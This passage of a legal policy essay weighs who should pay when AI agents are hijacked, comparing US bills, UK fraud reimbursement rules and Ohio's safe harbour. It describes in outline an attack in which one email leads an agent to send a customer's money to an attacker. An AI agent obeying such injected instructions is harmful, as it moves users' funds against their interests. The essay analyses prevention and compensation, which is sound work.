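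Supporters argue that liability gives companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of his party.

The Hawley-Murphy bill might not help the manufacturer. The manufacturer's agent had permission to change the record it changed, so it did not hack anyone. The manufacturer also operates the agent, so a rule that makes operators pay would leave the loss with the manufacturer.

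Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability for deployers would impede the use of agents unless companies could manage and insure the risk. They have an interest in this argument because they are proposing a system for doing so. The concern is still reasonable, because a small deployer can't inspect the model and may have little choice about the agent's design.

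Placing liability on the vendor makes more sense, because the vendor sets the defaults for every customer. If an attacker used one email to steal $50,000 from each of the vendor's 200 customers, the vendor would owe $10 million, most of a year's revenue. That risk would give it a strong reason to add an approval step, but if it went bankrupt before paying, the victims would recover little. Strict liability therefore needs compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. The statute would also have to cover purely financial losses and override liability caps, or business victims would still recover little.

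British banks face a comparable rule. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule works partly because banks are large and can block payments, whereas many agent vendors are small and never handle the money.

Customers might also become less careful if the vendor always pays. A law could reduce the award when the customer turned off a safeguard, but the parties would then argue about fault again.

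### Reduced liability for meeting a standard

As introduced, a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it published and followed a safety protocol, published a transparency report, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms include at least $1 billion in property damage from conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it.

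This protection would answer the fear that publication creates liability, but it has two serious flaws. A developer could qualify with a weak protocol because it chooses its own risk thresholds. The protection also applies only when losses are enormous. Companies that each lost $50,000 to the same email would keep whatever claims they have against the developer if there were 1,000 of them, but could lose those claims if there were 20,000.

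SB 315, which Illinois did enact, contains no such protection, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes one.

Ohio has a narrower model for data breaches. Since 2018, a company whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework has had a defence to tort claims that poor security caused a breach. The same approach would work for agents only if the framework covered the agent's permissions. Otherwise, a vendor could qualify for the defence with good passwords and encryption even if its agent would send money on an attacker's instructions.

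A limit on vendors' liability would work better if it depended on safeguards that an outsider can check. For example, the law could limit a vendor's liability to $300,000 per customer if its software blocks payments to unverified accounts by default and the vendor carries insurance in case the block fails. The limit should not apply once the vendor knows of a working exploit and does not fix it.
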